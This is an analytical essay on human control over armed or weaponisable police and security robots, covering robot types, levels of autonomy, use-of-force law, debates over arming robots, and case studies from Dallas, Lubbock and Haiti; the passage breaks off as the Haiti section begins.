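# Human control over armed or weaponisable robots in policing, security and counter-terrorism

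## Police and security robots, and the ways people control them

Officers send police and security robots to places they would rather not go themselves, such as up to a suspicious package, through a broken window, or down the stairs to a basement where someone has a rifle. Some roll on tracks or wheels, some walk on four legs, and some fly. Police forces, border agencies and counter-terrorism units buy them mainly to look, listen, carry things and talk to people. FEMA's *03OE-07-ROBT*, an entry in the US emergency management agency's list of equipment that federal grants can pay for, gives their uses as work with explosives and hazardous materials, tactical police work, search and rescue, and surveillance. The Law Enforcement Drone Association, which trains and certifies police pilots, estimates that 6,000 American agencies now have drones, according to NPR's *U.S. restrictions on Chinese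 drones are hurting cash-strapped police departments* (2026).

Most of these robots carry no weapon, but many could. A robot is weaponisable if it could carry or deliver a weapon without being redesigned. Weaponisation means fitting a weapon to a robot or using the robot itself to injure someone. The force need not be lethal. Tear gas, electric-shock devices and rubber bullets are less-lethal weapons, meant to stop a person without killing, though they sometimes kill. A robot fitted with a Taser therefore counts as armed, just as one with a gun does.

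### The machines

The tracked bomb-disposal robot is a long-established type. According to the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm, it is useful because it lets the technician stay away from the bomb for longer. Even a robot that cannot disable the bomb can send back information that helps the technician choose tools before approaching.

A maker's data sheet, L3Harris' *T7 Robotic System* (2025), describes one of the heavier robots, which weighs 322 kg and can climb stairs. Its arm reaches out 2.2 metres and can lift at least 27 kg when fully extended. An operator can drive it by radio from a kilometre away if there is a clear line of sight. It has cameras on its mast, gripper and corners, and its accessories include two-way audio and firing circuits. It can also carry up to four disruptors, which are tubes that shoot water or a solid slug into a bomb to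 break it apart before it explodes.

Robots of this class can clearly carry weapons. A disruptor is already close to being a gun, though officers aim it at parcels. SecPro lists a shotgun mounting for its bomb-disposal robot alongside mountings for two disruptors. Northrop Grumman's *Unmanned Ground Systems* offers a Taser as an option on a small model, along with accessory rails of the type found on rifles. Police can use a robot's shotgun to break open doors, but the same firearm can fire live rounds at people, as *Drones and robots* points out. That source is from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigns against armed police robots. A robot that can carry an explosive charge to a package can also carry one to a person. Dallas police used a robot this way in 2016 and became the first to kill a suspect with one, as Har and Lauer (2022) reported in *San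 Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*.

Four-legged robots are lighter and handle stairs and doors better. The best known is Spot, from the American company Boston Dynamics. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists the robot's weight as 33.8 kg and its recommended load as up to 20.43 kg, while the company's product page, *Spot*, gives the load as 14 kg. Either load is several times the weight of a loaded rifle. The optional arm reaches just under a metre and lifts up to 11 kg, according to figures Boston Dynamics (2023) published for academic buyers.

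Boston Dynamics' Spot robot can carry different equipment on its back, where two rails hold the equipment in place and two ports supply power and data. The company's *Payload Developer Guide* defines a payload as "any device attached to the robot", and the simplest type in the guide is an inert object with no connection to the robot's electronics. This design lets users replace a gas sensor with a better camera, but it also lets them attach a weapon without rebuilding the robot. Being able to carry a gun does not mean that Spot can aim it well. According to the specifications, tall or off-centre loads can make the robot unstable, and a gun on a mount is such a load.

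Police ordinarily use robot dogs as mobile cameras. The one at the Camden County Sheriff's Office in New Jersey is unarmed, and officers drive it with a tablet or a game controller and talk to suspects through it, according to FOX 29's *Police robot dog controlled with Xbox controller can help with de-escalation*.

EFF describes patrol robots as large rolling cylinders that can follow a set route through a park or parking garage, with cameras and sometimes licence-plate readers. They move with less human help than bomb robots do. They also seem the least weaponisable of the robots discussed here, because they have no arm to pick things up or put them down.

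Small drones are at the other extreme. NPR describes a sheriff's officer in Ocean County, New Jersey, who flew a small camera drone through a shot-out window to look for a gunman while the tactical team waited. Nothing about that drone suggests a weapon, but a drone can be given a new function very quickly and with simple materials. In June 2026, deputies in Sacramento wanted to take a knife from the hand of an unresponsive man in a garage, so they taped a vehicle-recovery magnet to the underside of a drone, flew it to within inches of him and lifted the knife away. NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026) calls this a national first. The improvisation may well have spared the man and the deputies a fight.

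A drop mechanism is a catch that releases a drone's load on a signal. Like a ground robot's arm, it can deliver a grenade as easily as a phone for a hostage-taker. Amaya, in *Haiti among nations using drones for organised crime*, reports that gangs in Latin America buy commercial drones online and fit them with explosives, and that analysts in Mexico see a move towards larger models because they can lift more.

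The last group is guns on fixed mounts that an operator fires remotely. They are built as weapons, not adapted into them. South Korea and Israel both use stationary sentry guns, which are included here mainly because they show that a weapon can be autonomous in some functions and not others. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates four functions of a weapon: moving, navigating, targeting and triggering. According to the paper, Samsung's sentry gun finds targets by itself with motion detectors but does not fire by itself. For all the robots in this section, it is therefore more useful to ask which functions they perform alone than whether they are autonomous.

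### Who decides what

On 6 March 2024 a man in Barnstable, Massachusetts, fired at police with a rifle and barricaded himself in a house. State troopers sent in three remote-controlled robots, two on tracks and a four-legged Spot named Roscoe, according to Boston Dynamics's website. Roscoe checked the two main floors and found the man in the basement. The man knocked it over twice, then shot it three times, cutting off its communications. Police used tear gas and arrested him, according to WBUR's *Mass. robotic police dog shot multiple times* (2024).

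This was teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot and triggers each action from a distance. Some of the movement was still automated, because Spot controls its own legs and has a function that keeps it a set distance from stationary objects. In practice, teleoperation means that the operator chooses where the robot goes and what it looks at, as the trooper did here.

Under supervised autonomy, a robot moves or detects things by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, the robot might find its own way from room to room, and its software might mark a shape in the basement as a person holding something long, while an officer watches the video and can take over. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The robot would become one if it carried a gun and officers switched the gun on at the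 front door with an instruction to fire at anyone holding a rifle, then did nothing more.

The table follows one decision after another through that house, on the assumption (false in Barnstable) that the robot is armed.

| Decision | Teleoperation | Supervised autonomy | Autonomous weapon system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to go | Operator steers | Robot finds its way, officer watches | Robot finds its way |
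| Whether that shape is a man with a rifle | Operator judges from the video | Software suggests, officer checks | Software settles it |
| Whether to use force on him | Officers | Officers | Software, on criteria that someone set earlier |
| Pulling the trigger | Operator | Operator | Weapon |
| Calling it off | Operator, while the radio link holds | Officer, while watching and while the link holds | A person, if the design and the time allow |

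Most of the difficulties arise in the bottom right-hand cell. An override is any way for a person to stop, change or forbid what a robot is doing. A weapon with an override is still autonomous if it fires whenever nobody objects. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine a weapon whose supervisor has a veto but very little time to use it, and ask whether a human controls that weapon. They don't answer, and I doubt anyone could without knowing how many seconds the supervisor has and what she can see.

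Their own contribution is to divide "human control" into two kinds. One is direct control, which covers what a person can do to the machine while it is working. A human in the loop operates the system continuously, as a driver operates a car, while a human on the loop lets the system act but can override it. Remote control may take either form and requires a qualified operator, a two-way communication link and enough information on the screen to follow events.

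Indirect control concerns how far people can trust the machine's performance, and most of it happens before the machine is deployed. Engineers test the hardware and software, lawyers review the weapon, and designers fit a data recorder and a way to signal malfunctions. These steps are meant to make the system behave predictably when nobody is correcting it. Firlej and Taeihagh warn that this gets harder with software that keeps learning in use, because no test programme can cover every way it might respond.

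The Barnstable incident shows why a police force needs both direct control of a robot and control through its design. The troopers controlled Roscoe directly until a bullet ended that control. After that, what the robot did depended on its design, including its lost-link behaviour, which is what a robot is set to do when it loses contact with its operator. An unarmed robot that stops working in a basement is a costly inconvenience, but if the robot were armed, officers would want to have settled its lost-link behaviour long before any shooting started.

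An operator can also have direct control in name only, even when the link works perfectly. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to the United Nations as saying that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the weapon recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment". Psychologists call this automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it enough.

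This scheme should be applied to police with some caution, because Firlej and Taeihagh did not study them. They derived it from public American documents from 2012 to 2018 on military weapons and self-driving cars, and they examined what the rules require, not whether the rules work. The distinction still applies to police robots because it concerns the machine and its operator, but the military rules it draws on do not bind a sheriff's office.

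### When police may use force

The rules that apply to police start from the suspect's right to life. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) set the usual test. Officers must try non-violent means first and may use force only if those fail or have no prospect of working (necessity). Force must be proportionate to the seriousness of the offence and to the legitimate aim. Officers may use firearms only in narrower cases, chiefly against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and must normally give a warning. They may intentionally use lethal force with firearms only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The Principles are not a treaty, but many of their key norms are widely regarded as binding international law, according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*.

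In war, by contrast, a soldier may attack enemy fighters because they are enemy fighters, whether or not they threaten anyone at that moment. Proportionality in war means weighing harm to civilians against military advantage, while in policing it also takes account of harm to the suspect. A robot that can reliably tell whether a man has a rifle provides much of the information a soldier needs to decide whether to attack. It provides very little of what a police officer needs, because the officer must judge whether someone will die without immediate action.

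An operator who is safe outside will find it harder to claim self-defence than an officer on the basement stairs. When the man in Barnstable shot Roscoe, he destroyed property, and that shot alone put nobody's life at risk. The argument is weaker when other people are in range, as in the Ocean County siege, where the gunman's bullets hit neighbouring houses and cars.

In Haiti, military and police thinking about lethal force have begun to merge. Paton Walsh and Hu (2026) report in *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* that a police task force working with Prince, a private security businessman, has carried out more than 2,000 drone strikes there. Prince told them that "wars are won by taking significant numbers of enemy manpower off the battlefield". The UN human rights office has since reminded all security forces in the country that they must follow the police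 standard, which allows lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life (Arab News, *UN urges forces in Haiti to use deadly force only as last resort*).

Nearly all the armed police robots known so far have had a person at the controls. No public register of them exists, so this claim is based on examples. The Dallas machine was a remote-controlled bomb robot, and EFF describes calls to arm remote-controlled police drones. The claim is least certain for Haiti, where there have been thousands of strikes and the programme is secretive.

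Much of the public argument about "killer robots" may not apply to policing, because it has centred on autonomous weapons in war, most visibly in the treaty talks at the United Nations. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) uses those talks to draw attention to police robots at home. A ban on machines that choose their own targets would not have made the Dallas robot illegal, because a person operated it remotely. Campaigners and diplomats often invoke the standard of meaningful human control. Its definition is contested, but most versions require a person to understand, decide on and be answerable for each use of force. Teleoperation guarantees that a person pressed the button, but not that the operator could see enough through the camera or that a named official had authorised the use of the robot for force in that incident.

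## Arguments over whether unarmed robots lead to armed ones

Police could arm many of the robots they already own, but so far they have rarely done so. People expect this to change for several reasons, and one can be wrong while another is right. A department might come to arm its robots gradually over years of ordinary use, or suddenly because a siege is going badly or a company offers it a Taser mount. Those who expect robots to stay unarmed, or to reduce violence, also have more than one reason. Most of the arguments come from American lawyers and campaigners, who can show how each outcome might happen but not how often it will.

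### Function creep

Function creep occurs when police buy a tool for one task and then use it for others that nobody approved at the outset. In 2021 EFF gave function creep as a reason to ban all armed police robots, including remote-controlled ones and those with less-lethal weapons. One of its examples is the cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone mast to locate phones. It was first used on foreign battlefields, then domestically against terrorism, and later to help police catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. Reason (2020), a libertarian magazine, points to SWAT teams, which American police set up for hostage-takings, barricades and riots, though fewer than one in ten SWAT raids now involves dangers of that kind.

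The argument depends on three assumptions: police find new uses for equipment they already have, nobody has to approve each new use, and one of those uses will eventually be force. The examples support the first two much better than the third, because SWAT teams carried guns from the start and cell-site simulators have spread widely without becoming weapons.

Unarmed robots have also been used for purposes beyond those they were promoted for. Robot dogs are usually promoted as tools for hostage and barricade incidents, but *It's Simply Too Dangerous to Arm Robots* (Stanley, 2022), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), reports that police in Honolulu used theirs to scout homeless encampments. A drone whose owner had already considered arming it is a better test of whether unarmed robots lead to armed ones. *Armed Drones and Ethical Policing* (Enemark, 2021) recounts that US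 Customs and Border Protection was reportedly interested in putting "non-lethal" weapons on its drones as early as 2010. In May 2020 the agency diverted a Predator-class drone from the Canadian border to circle over protests in Minneapolis for about three hours. This was plainly function creep, but the drone still carried only a camera ten years after the agency had considered weapons.

The closest precedent for unarmed robots leading to armed ones is military. An interviewee told Baker, who writes for Army Technology, that armed forces first deployed drones with assurances that they were for reconnaissance only, and armed them later. In *Policing Police Robots*, the law professor Joh (2016) argues that what develops in the military often reaches the police, as surplus grenade launchers and mine-resistant vehicles have. Davis, in *Theorizing the advent of weaponized drones as techniques of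 domestic paramilitary policing*, sees the same pattern in the Dallas killing.

Enemark objects that police departments mostly buy small commercial drones of the type hobbyists fly, not old military Predators. He accepts that military attitudes can spread to police without military equipment, which would matter because soldiers have much wider permission to kill than police do. Even so, if departments keep finding new jobs for robots over many years and none involves force, the function-creep argument will have failed to explain weaponisation, though it may still explain the growth of surveillance.

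### Improvisation and sales

Officers can improvise an armed robot without any gradual change beforehand. They need a robot, something dangerous to put on it, a crisis with few good options, and no rule that stops them. In Dallas they had all of these, and they turned a bomb-disposal robot into what Joh, in *Police Robots Need to Be Regulated to Avoid Potential Risks*, calls a "makeshift weapon". A department that had used such a robot only on suspicious packages for twenty years could still use it to kill someone within hours.

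The claim is hard to disprove because it predicts long quiet periods. The best evidence against it would be a series of sieges in which commanders had a robot and explosives available, considered combining them and decided not to. But a department has little reason to publish a plan it rejected.

One improvised use can also lead to planned ones. After the Dallas attack, people asked Taser International whether it could mount its weapon on an unmanned vehicle, according to a company statement that Enemark quotes. Dallas officers had used their robot as a last resort, but six years later San Francisco police cited the attack when they asked for a policy that would let them kill people with robots, according to *Killer robots take on critics in a major showdown over policing* (Carpenter, 2023).

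Companies might also create the demand themselves. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) describes competition among police-technology companies as a race to the bottom that brings ever more intrusive products to market with little public discussion. This competition would lead to armed robots only if weapons made robots more profitable and police wanted them. Whether weapons add profit depends on what else a company sells. A maker of stun guns gains from every robot that carries one, while a company that rents robots to factories and universities could lose customers if one of its machines killed somebody. Vendors are not much of a cause if police do not buy the armed models on sale. They are involved if they supply armed robots at the request of police, but in that case they did not create the demand.

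### Distance and the decision to use force

Another argument is that force becomes too easy to use when it doesn't endanger police. In *On Robot-delivered Bombs*, Scherer (2016) writes that military commanders think carefully before sending pilots into danger but presumably hesitate less over a drone strike, and that a police chief choosing between an assault team and a robot may respond the same way. He finds the robot bomb in Dallas fairly reasonable in the circumstances, but worries that police will be tempted to use the method in less exceptional ones.

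EFF adds that an officer watching a laptop miles away generally knows less about the danger, and about the chances of calming things down, than one at the scene. The remote officer may also feel less empathy. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that when several people watch the same screen and decide together, each may feel less responsible. They also say that a group under less pressure might make a calmer decision, and that the question needs more study. *'Drones for good'* reports that officers in a Dutch police drone team felt emotionally distant from the core of police work but remained strongly committed to its values, which gives some support to both views. The study covers only how officers see their work, so it can't show whether they would use more force.

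The operator's distance is also the basis for the opposite argument, that robots save lives. An officer facing a man she believes is armed may shoot out of fear, and may be wrong about what he is holding. A robot's operator does not need to shoot first and can wait for a better view or a trained negotiator. A robot may also allow milder force when force is necessary. Isaacs and colleagues point out that an officer has to stand fairly close to use a Taser, which often rules it out against someone with a gun. A robot could carry the Taser into range.

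Unarmed robots can provide much of this benefit by giving police time, distance and information. In Chula Vista, California, police sent an unarmed drone after someone reported a man waving a gun. The drone's operator saw that the "gun" was a lighter and told the officers who were on their way. The case for arming such a machine has to rest on the additional lives that a Taser or a gas canister would save.

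A Taser on a robot may save someone's life if officers would otherwise have shot them, but if officers would have kept talking, it adds a painful and sometimes dangerous shock to an incident that might have ended without one. Joh cites a count of at least 48 people who died in 2015 in incidents where police used Tasers. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, warned in 2014 that police may rely on the label "less lethal" and fail to assess whether the force is excessive, as Common Dreams (2014) reported.

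The arguments for and against distance can therefore both be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a police force handles 100 sieges a year and shoots someone in ten of them. Armed robots might prevent six of those shootings but also lead commanders to use a Taser in fifteen sieges that would have ended through negotiation. The police would probably kill fewer people but use force more often. Whether the robots were judged a success would depend on whether the assessment counted only deaths or every use of force.

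A fair comparison would also need similar sieges with and without robots. These are hard to find because police tend to send robots to the most dangerous incidents, where force is more likely anyway. A higher rate of force in incidents with robots would therefore not by itself prove the distance argument. Similarly, a department that shot fewer people after buying robots might also have changed its training that year.

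### When the officer is not in danger

The self-defence argument is about whether police who wanted to kill with a robot could justify it. Police may normally kill only to stop an imminent threat to life, and officers who shoot someone often say their own life was in danger. An operator outside can't say this when a suspect shoots her robot, as the man in Barnstable did, so she needs another justification for lethal force.

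Isaacs and colleagues reach this conclusion by comparison with police pat-downs. American officers who stop someone may pat them down for weapons if they suspect danger, because the person could hurt a nearby officer. A robot faces no such danger, so this justification does not apply. They extend the reasoning to gunfire, arguing that shooting at a police robot hardly justifies force in the way that shooting at human officers may.

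Joh is less certain about whether police robots should be allowed to defend themselves. She writes that they should not be if courts treat robots as mere property. But courts might decide that a robot is something more, and she considers whether it could then respond with proportionate, non-lethal force that a human has authorised. She is discussing more capable future machines, and it seems hard to treat a radio-controlled bomb-disposal robot as anything more than property.

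Still, the argument does not rule out deadly force to protect other people. American constitutional law allows such force against someone who threatens serious physical harm "either to the officer or to others". Moving the operator to safety does not protect hostages, officers on the cordon or neighbours within range, like those in Ocean County. *Policebots Revisited* (2025), a blog essay that otherwise favours using robots to capture people alive, accepts lethal force where a hostage-taker would probably kill while the robot was trying to subdue him.

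What police may do is harder to settle when the suspect can reach nobody unless officers go in. Dallas's police chief appealed to this risk when he said that other options would have put his officers in grave danger, but officers face that danger only if a commander sends them in. Heyns, as Enemark explains, divides necessity into three parts. Force must be the least harmful means available, it must be no greater than the aim requires, and its timing matters. If the cordon is secure and the suspect is alone, waiting is less harmful, and the threat to an assault team is not yet imminent. If he can shoot past the cordon or set off a bomb, people may die while police wait. Whether he is a lawful target may therefore change from moment to moment, depending on who else he can reach.

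Owning a robot also gives police more ways to avoid killing. A machine that can deliver a bomb can usually deliver tear gas or a stun grenade, according to the politics blog Duck of Minerva. The more such options police have, the harder it is to show that only lethal force would have worked. Under Enemark's principle of precaution, the state must try to make lethal force less likely, starting when it plans the operation. On that view, a commander with an unarmed robot available may have to explain why she sent in an officer instead.

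Courts may not follow this reasoning. Under the US Supreme Court's test, judges ask what a reasonable officer at the scene would have done and make allowances for split-second decisions in tense conditions. Joh argues that this test works poorly for robots because it assumes an officer who is afraid and may make mistakes. A robot's operator, away from the scene, may have hours to decide.

The ACLU said in 2016 that the choice of weapon does not necessarily change the constitutional test, and Scherer wants the same lethal-force policy for remote and in-person force. Isaacs and colleagues think police should have less latitude when they are safe. These positions differ less than they seem to, because the same rule is stricter for someone who is in no danger. They would seriously conflict if courts gave a safe operator as much benefit of the doubt as they give a frightened officer.

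Weapons that decide for themselves raise a further problem. In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) starts from the premise that the state authorises police to use violence to keep the peace and protect people from an immediate threat. In a companion paper, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, he asks whether computer-controlled robots could meet the legal and moral requirements for using force. Heyns (2016), in *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems (AWS) during domestic law enforcement*, concludes that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in policing. He argues that where people keep meaningful control, they should meet higher standards of responsibility because they have more control over the force they use.

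Heyns also warned in 2014 that remote force makes it less clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Scherer disagrees about teleoperation, arguing that an operator who detonates a bomb remotely is as liable as a sniper who pulls a trigger. He is right about the person who presses the button, but Heyns's concern is stronger where one officer steers the robot, another watches the video and a commander gives the order from elsewhere.

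### Whether restraint can last

The simplest reason to doubt that unarmed robots lead to armed ones is that any such shift has been so slow. Bomb squads have used robots for decades, and by 2016 local American police departments had hundreds of them, according to Joh. In early 2023 Carpenter still described Dallas as the only known case in which American local police had killed someone with a robot. If merely owning a weaponisable robot made weaponisation likely, there should have been many more cases.

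This evidence is better for deaths than for other uses of force. No US federal agency tracks how often police use robots to kill or injure people, and an incident with tear gas may attract little attention outside the town where it happens. Even if police have rarely used robots for force so far, that could change. In 2021 Enemark knew of no police force that had used an armed drone violently. The drone strikes in Haiti have since changed that, though they do not show that unarmed drones led to armed ones.

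Campaigners want a ban instead of restraint, but police have objected that a ban ignores real emergencies. In 2022, San Francisco's police cited the gunman who killed 58 people from a Las Vegas hotel room. Their draft policy allowed deadly robot force only when the risk to life was "imminent and outweighs any other force option", according to The Appeal's *Cops Are Asking to Kill People With Robots. What Could Go Wrong?*. After a public outcry, the department called the debate "distorted" and a distraction from stopping mass killings.

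EFF accepts that an armed robot might appear reasonable in unusual circumstances, but it wants a ban even then because it expects the exceptions to spread. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a rule written for extreme emergencies would still be limited to them ten years later.

The ACLU's position has hardened. In 2016 it said that killing by remote-controlled robot might be appropriate in certain extraordinary situations. By 2022 Stanley was arguing on its behalf against all robot force, dismissing such situations as "movie-plot scenarios" that make up a tiny part of the force police use. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, proposes a moratorium on lethal and less-lethal robot force, which could last until a task force has studied the subject. It argues that even supporters of armed robots have reason to want rules, because the public may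 turn against search-and-rescue robots too if an unregulated attempt goes wrong.

Public opposition has stopped some proposals. San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy allowing police robots to use deadly force in a first vote, then sent it back to committee after a week of protest. Oakland's police chief dropped the idea of a robot with a shotgun after a similar reaction. But both cities backed down in calm conditions, and a ban that survived a massacre would be stronger evidence that public opposition can keep robots unarmed. The International Association of Chiefs of Police says that police drones should carry no weapons, but Enemark notes that its reason is that the public would probably object, so it would have little reason to keep that position if the public stopped objecting.

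Joh gives two other reasons to expect bans to fail. First, a city that allows robots with Tasers has already accepted that some people will die, which makes it harder to firmly rule out guns. Second, she expects American police to reject any ban once criminals use armed robots. Gangs in Latin America already fit drones with explosives, but criminal use of armed robots has not yet tested a ban in an American city.

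### Predictions

These arguments lead to different expectations about what police will do:

- If function creep leads to weapons, the departments that use robots most widely for routine work will be among the first to ask for armed ones.
- If improvisation is the main route, armed uses will stay rare, will happen mostly during sieges, and will involve robots that police bought for something else.
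- If vendors are the main cause, armed models will go on sale before police ask for them, and departments will buy them.
- If distance makes force easier, police with armed robots will use force earlier than other police in similar sieges, including sieges where the suspect can reach nobody else.
- If robots save lives, police will shoot fewer people in sieges after they acquire unarmed robots. If weapons add to that benefit, departments with armed robots will have fewer deaths still.
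- If bans can hold, cities will keep them after a mass shooting, and commanders will obey them during one.

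## Cases in which police and security forces used robots as weapons

Only real cases can test these predictions, and the public record covers just a few well enough to compare: a killing and an arrest in Texas, a campaign of drone strikes in Haiti, and a remote-controlled turret at a West Bank checkpoint. The same questions apply to each: what the police or soldiers had bought the robot for, who decided to use it for force, what rule existed beforehand, who was at the controls, what could have stopped the robot, and what review followed. The answers are fullest for the Dallas killing, partly because the police chief spoke freely about it.

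### Dallas, July 2016

On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old army veteran, opened fire on police at a protest in Dallas against police shootings. He killed four city police officers and one transit officer, and wounded at least seven more. *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the standoff that followed. Police cornered Johnson in a building and exchanged gunfire with him for hours while a negotiator tried to persuade him to surrender. Johnson told the negotiator that officers would eventually find explosives, that he wanted to kill police and that "the end is coming".

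Accounts differ on where he was. DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) places him on the second floor of El Centro, a community college, while KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) places him in the college's parking garage. His position matters because two students hid in the college building overnight, too frightened to come out, until police led them to safety on Friday morning.

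The police chief, David Brown, told his tactical team to find a way to stop Johnson without exposing more officers to danger. The team proposed sending in the bomb squad's robot with an explosive charge. Brown later said they had improvised the idea in 15 or 20 minutes. He asked how much explosive they meant to use and told them, "Don't bring the building down." According to DW, Brown said he gave no other guidance. The officers drove the robot to the other side of a wall from Johnson and detonated the charge, which killed him.

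Brown, a senior official, gave the order and publicly took responsibility for it, which critics of remote force often fear will not happen. But he set only a goal and one limit, and left nearly all the other decisions to a team that was inventing the method as it went. Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (2023) describes body-camera footage in which officers discuss having a second robot ready in case the first "goes down again". One of the tactical officers then offers his team's robot for the explosion.

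That exchange is also the best public evidence on what could have stopped the attack. A person drove the robot, by cable or by radio, and Brown or the operators could have called off the attack at any moment before the detonation. If the robot had broken down, a spare would have let the team try again, but would not by itself have dealt with an explosive charge stranded a few feet from an armed man. The word "again" suggests that a robot had already failed that night, so the officers had good reason to consider this risk.

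The robot's model took several days to establish. Gizmodo's *Dallas Police Reveal Robot Used to Kill Suspect in Cop Shooting* reports that police identified it that Saturday as a Remotec Andros F5. Popular Science's *Police Used Bomb Disposal Robot To Kill A Dallas Shooting Suspect* records that on 11 July the department said on its official Twitter account that it was an Andros Mark V-A1. James also gives the Mark V-A1. The later statement is probably right, because police issued it after the model had attracted public interest and nothing suggests they withdrew it.

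Accounts differ on how the department got the robot. Brown said that it bought the machine in 2008 for $151,000. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* reports that it arrived in May 2016 through the Defense Department's 1033 programme, which passes surplus military equipment to police. MuckRock, a news site that obtains government documents through public-records requests, took the date from screenshots of social media posts. Brown's account fits better with a 2008 city document, described by Fortune (2016), in which Dallas police sought to buy a robot for no more than $207,671. If he is right, the department had owned the robot for eight years before using it as a weapon, the kind of long gap we would expect from the improvisation argument.

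On either account, police had the robot to inspect possible bombs. MuckRock asked for all the department's training material on it and received twelve pages, including seven slides from April 2003. Nothing in them suggests that anyone had considered using the robot against a person. The pages and Brown's description of the plan make it very unlikely that Dallas had a policy on killing with a robot, though they can't prove that no written rule existed. The department's ordinary rules on deadly force presumably still applied.

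Brown said at the time that police "saw no other option" (The Texas Tribune, 2016). Some people argued that police should have waited as long as it took, since Johnson had barricaded himself where he could not easily reach anyone else. Joe Pappalardo, then editor of the Dallas Observer, replied that any officer near that part of the college was in danger because Johnson had talked of a bomb.

Even if the choice of weapon makes no legal difference, police still needed a justification for lethal force when they set off the explosive, several hours into the siege. Whether they had one depends on whom Johnson could still harm, what he told the negotiator and whether the gunfire had stopped. According to KERA News, the authorities withheld evidence from the public, including the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations.

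In the main known review, prosecutors took the case to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges. In January 2018 it declined to charge the officers. The district attorney said her office had handled the case as it does all shootings by officers. A grand jury was a reasonable way to decide whether anyone had committed a crime, but it doesn't write policy, so it was a poor way to learn whether the chief should have set more conditions or whether the team had a safe plan for a stranded explosive charge. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* notes that little more is known about the decision to use the robot.

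Dallas has kept the option of using a robot as a weapon. A police spokeswoman told the Dallas Observer in 2023 that state law allowed it, though the uses she described were talking to suspects and making unsecured areas safer for officers. The newspaper found that the method had not spread and suggested that one reason was cost, since many bomb squads can't afford a robot. Cost may explain why some departments have no robot, but it is a weaker reason for restraint among those that do, especially as Brown said the Dallas robot still worked after the explosion.

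A better explanation may be that police usually have other ways to end a siege. In 2015 a gunman who had planted explosives attacked the Dallas police headquarters, and the department also used a bomb robot then. Popular Science reports that police shot him rather than using the robot to kill him. The department thus had a robot, explosives and an armed attacker on two occasions about a year apart, but used a robot as a weapon only once.

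### Tear gas and the weight of a robot

Police had begun to use robots for milder force before Dallas. James noted in 2016 that some departments had fitted robots to deliver tear gas, smoke grenades or flash grenades. An incident in Lubbock, Texas, in September 2024 shows both this kind of use and how an operator can go beyond it.

Officers had gone to a Days Inn to arrest a 39-year-old man wanted for tampering with his electronic monitoring device while on parole. He locked himself in his room and fired several shots at them, narrowly missing one, according to KFI AM 640's *Texas Man Shoots At Police Robot; Robot Dodges Bullet, Teargases Him* (2024). When the sheriff's tactical team arrived, he also shot at its negotiators, and a police sniper then shot and wounded him, as JOE's *The moment police robot tear gasses man and runs him over* (2024) reports. He still had his gun, so police sent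 the regional bomb squad's robot to the room.

The man threw a sheet over the robot and fired at it. The operator shook the sheet off and released tear gas into the room. A few minutes later the man crawled out through the broken window, and the operator drove the robot on top of him, according to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*. The standoff had lasted nearly two hours. Police arrested him on a charge of aggravated assault against a public servant.

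The use of gas is fairly easy to defend. The man had shot at two groups of officers and had kept his gun after a bullet hit him, so a team entering the room might well have killed him or lost an officer. Using the robot kept the two sides apart and risked, at worst, some bullet damage to the machine. This is the strongest kind of case for arming a robot with a less-lethal weapon, because officers had already used lethal force and the gas took the place of further lethal force.

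Driving the robot onto him needs a separate justification. He had left the room and was on the ground, so whether the force was reasonable depends on whether the gun was still within his reach. The robot's weight also matters. The Andros that Seattle's bomb squad used weighed 425 pounds (193 kg), according to The Intercept's *How the Dallas Police Used an Improvised Killer Robot* (2016), and a machine near that weight could seriously injure someone beneath it. Neither a rule on tear gas nor a ban on fitting weapons to robots would cover pinning a person, because a robot can do that without an added weapon.

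A person drove the Lubbock robot by remote control, although KFI's headline credits the robot with dodging the bullets. The sheet threatened that control because covering a robot can block its cameras as well as its gas. An operator who cannot see has no good way to judge whether the man in front of the robot has put down his gun. It is unclear whether Lubbock's police had a rule for that situation, who approved the gas, or whether anyone reviewed the operator's decision to drive the robot onto the man.

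Other uses of gas are hard to classify. In Levelland, about 30 miles west of Lubbock, a man held off police in a house from early afternoon until about 11.30 at night. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the county sheriff said that officers sent robots inside and then used gas, which drove him out. The gas may have come from a robot or from an officer with a launcher. The case involved an armed robot, as defined here, only if a robot released the gas; otherwise, the robots served only as cameras.

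### Haiti's explosive drones

The largest known programme of armed police robots began in Haiti on 1 March 2025. Gangs control most of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and the United States has designated two of the main gangs as terrorist organisations. The government created a task force to attack the gangs with small quadcopters carrying explosives, and hired Vectus Global, Erik Prince's security company, to help. The US ambassador has confirmed that the State Department licensed the company to export defence services to Haiti, according to Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). The note also reproduces long extracts from the main human rights investigations.

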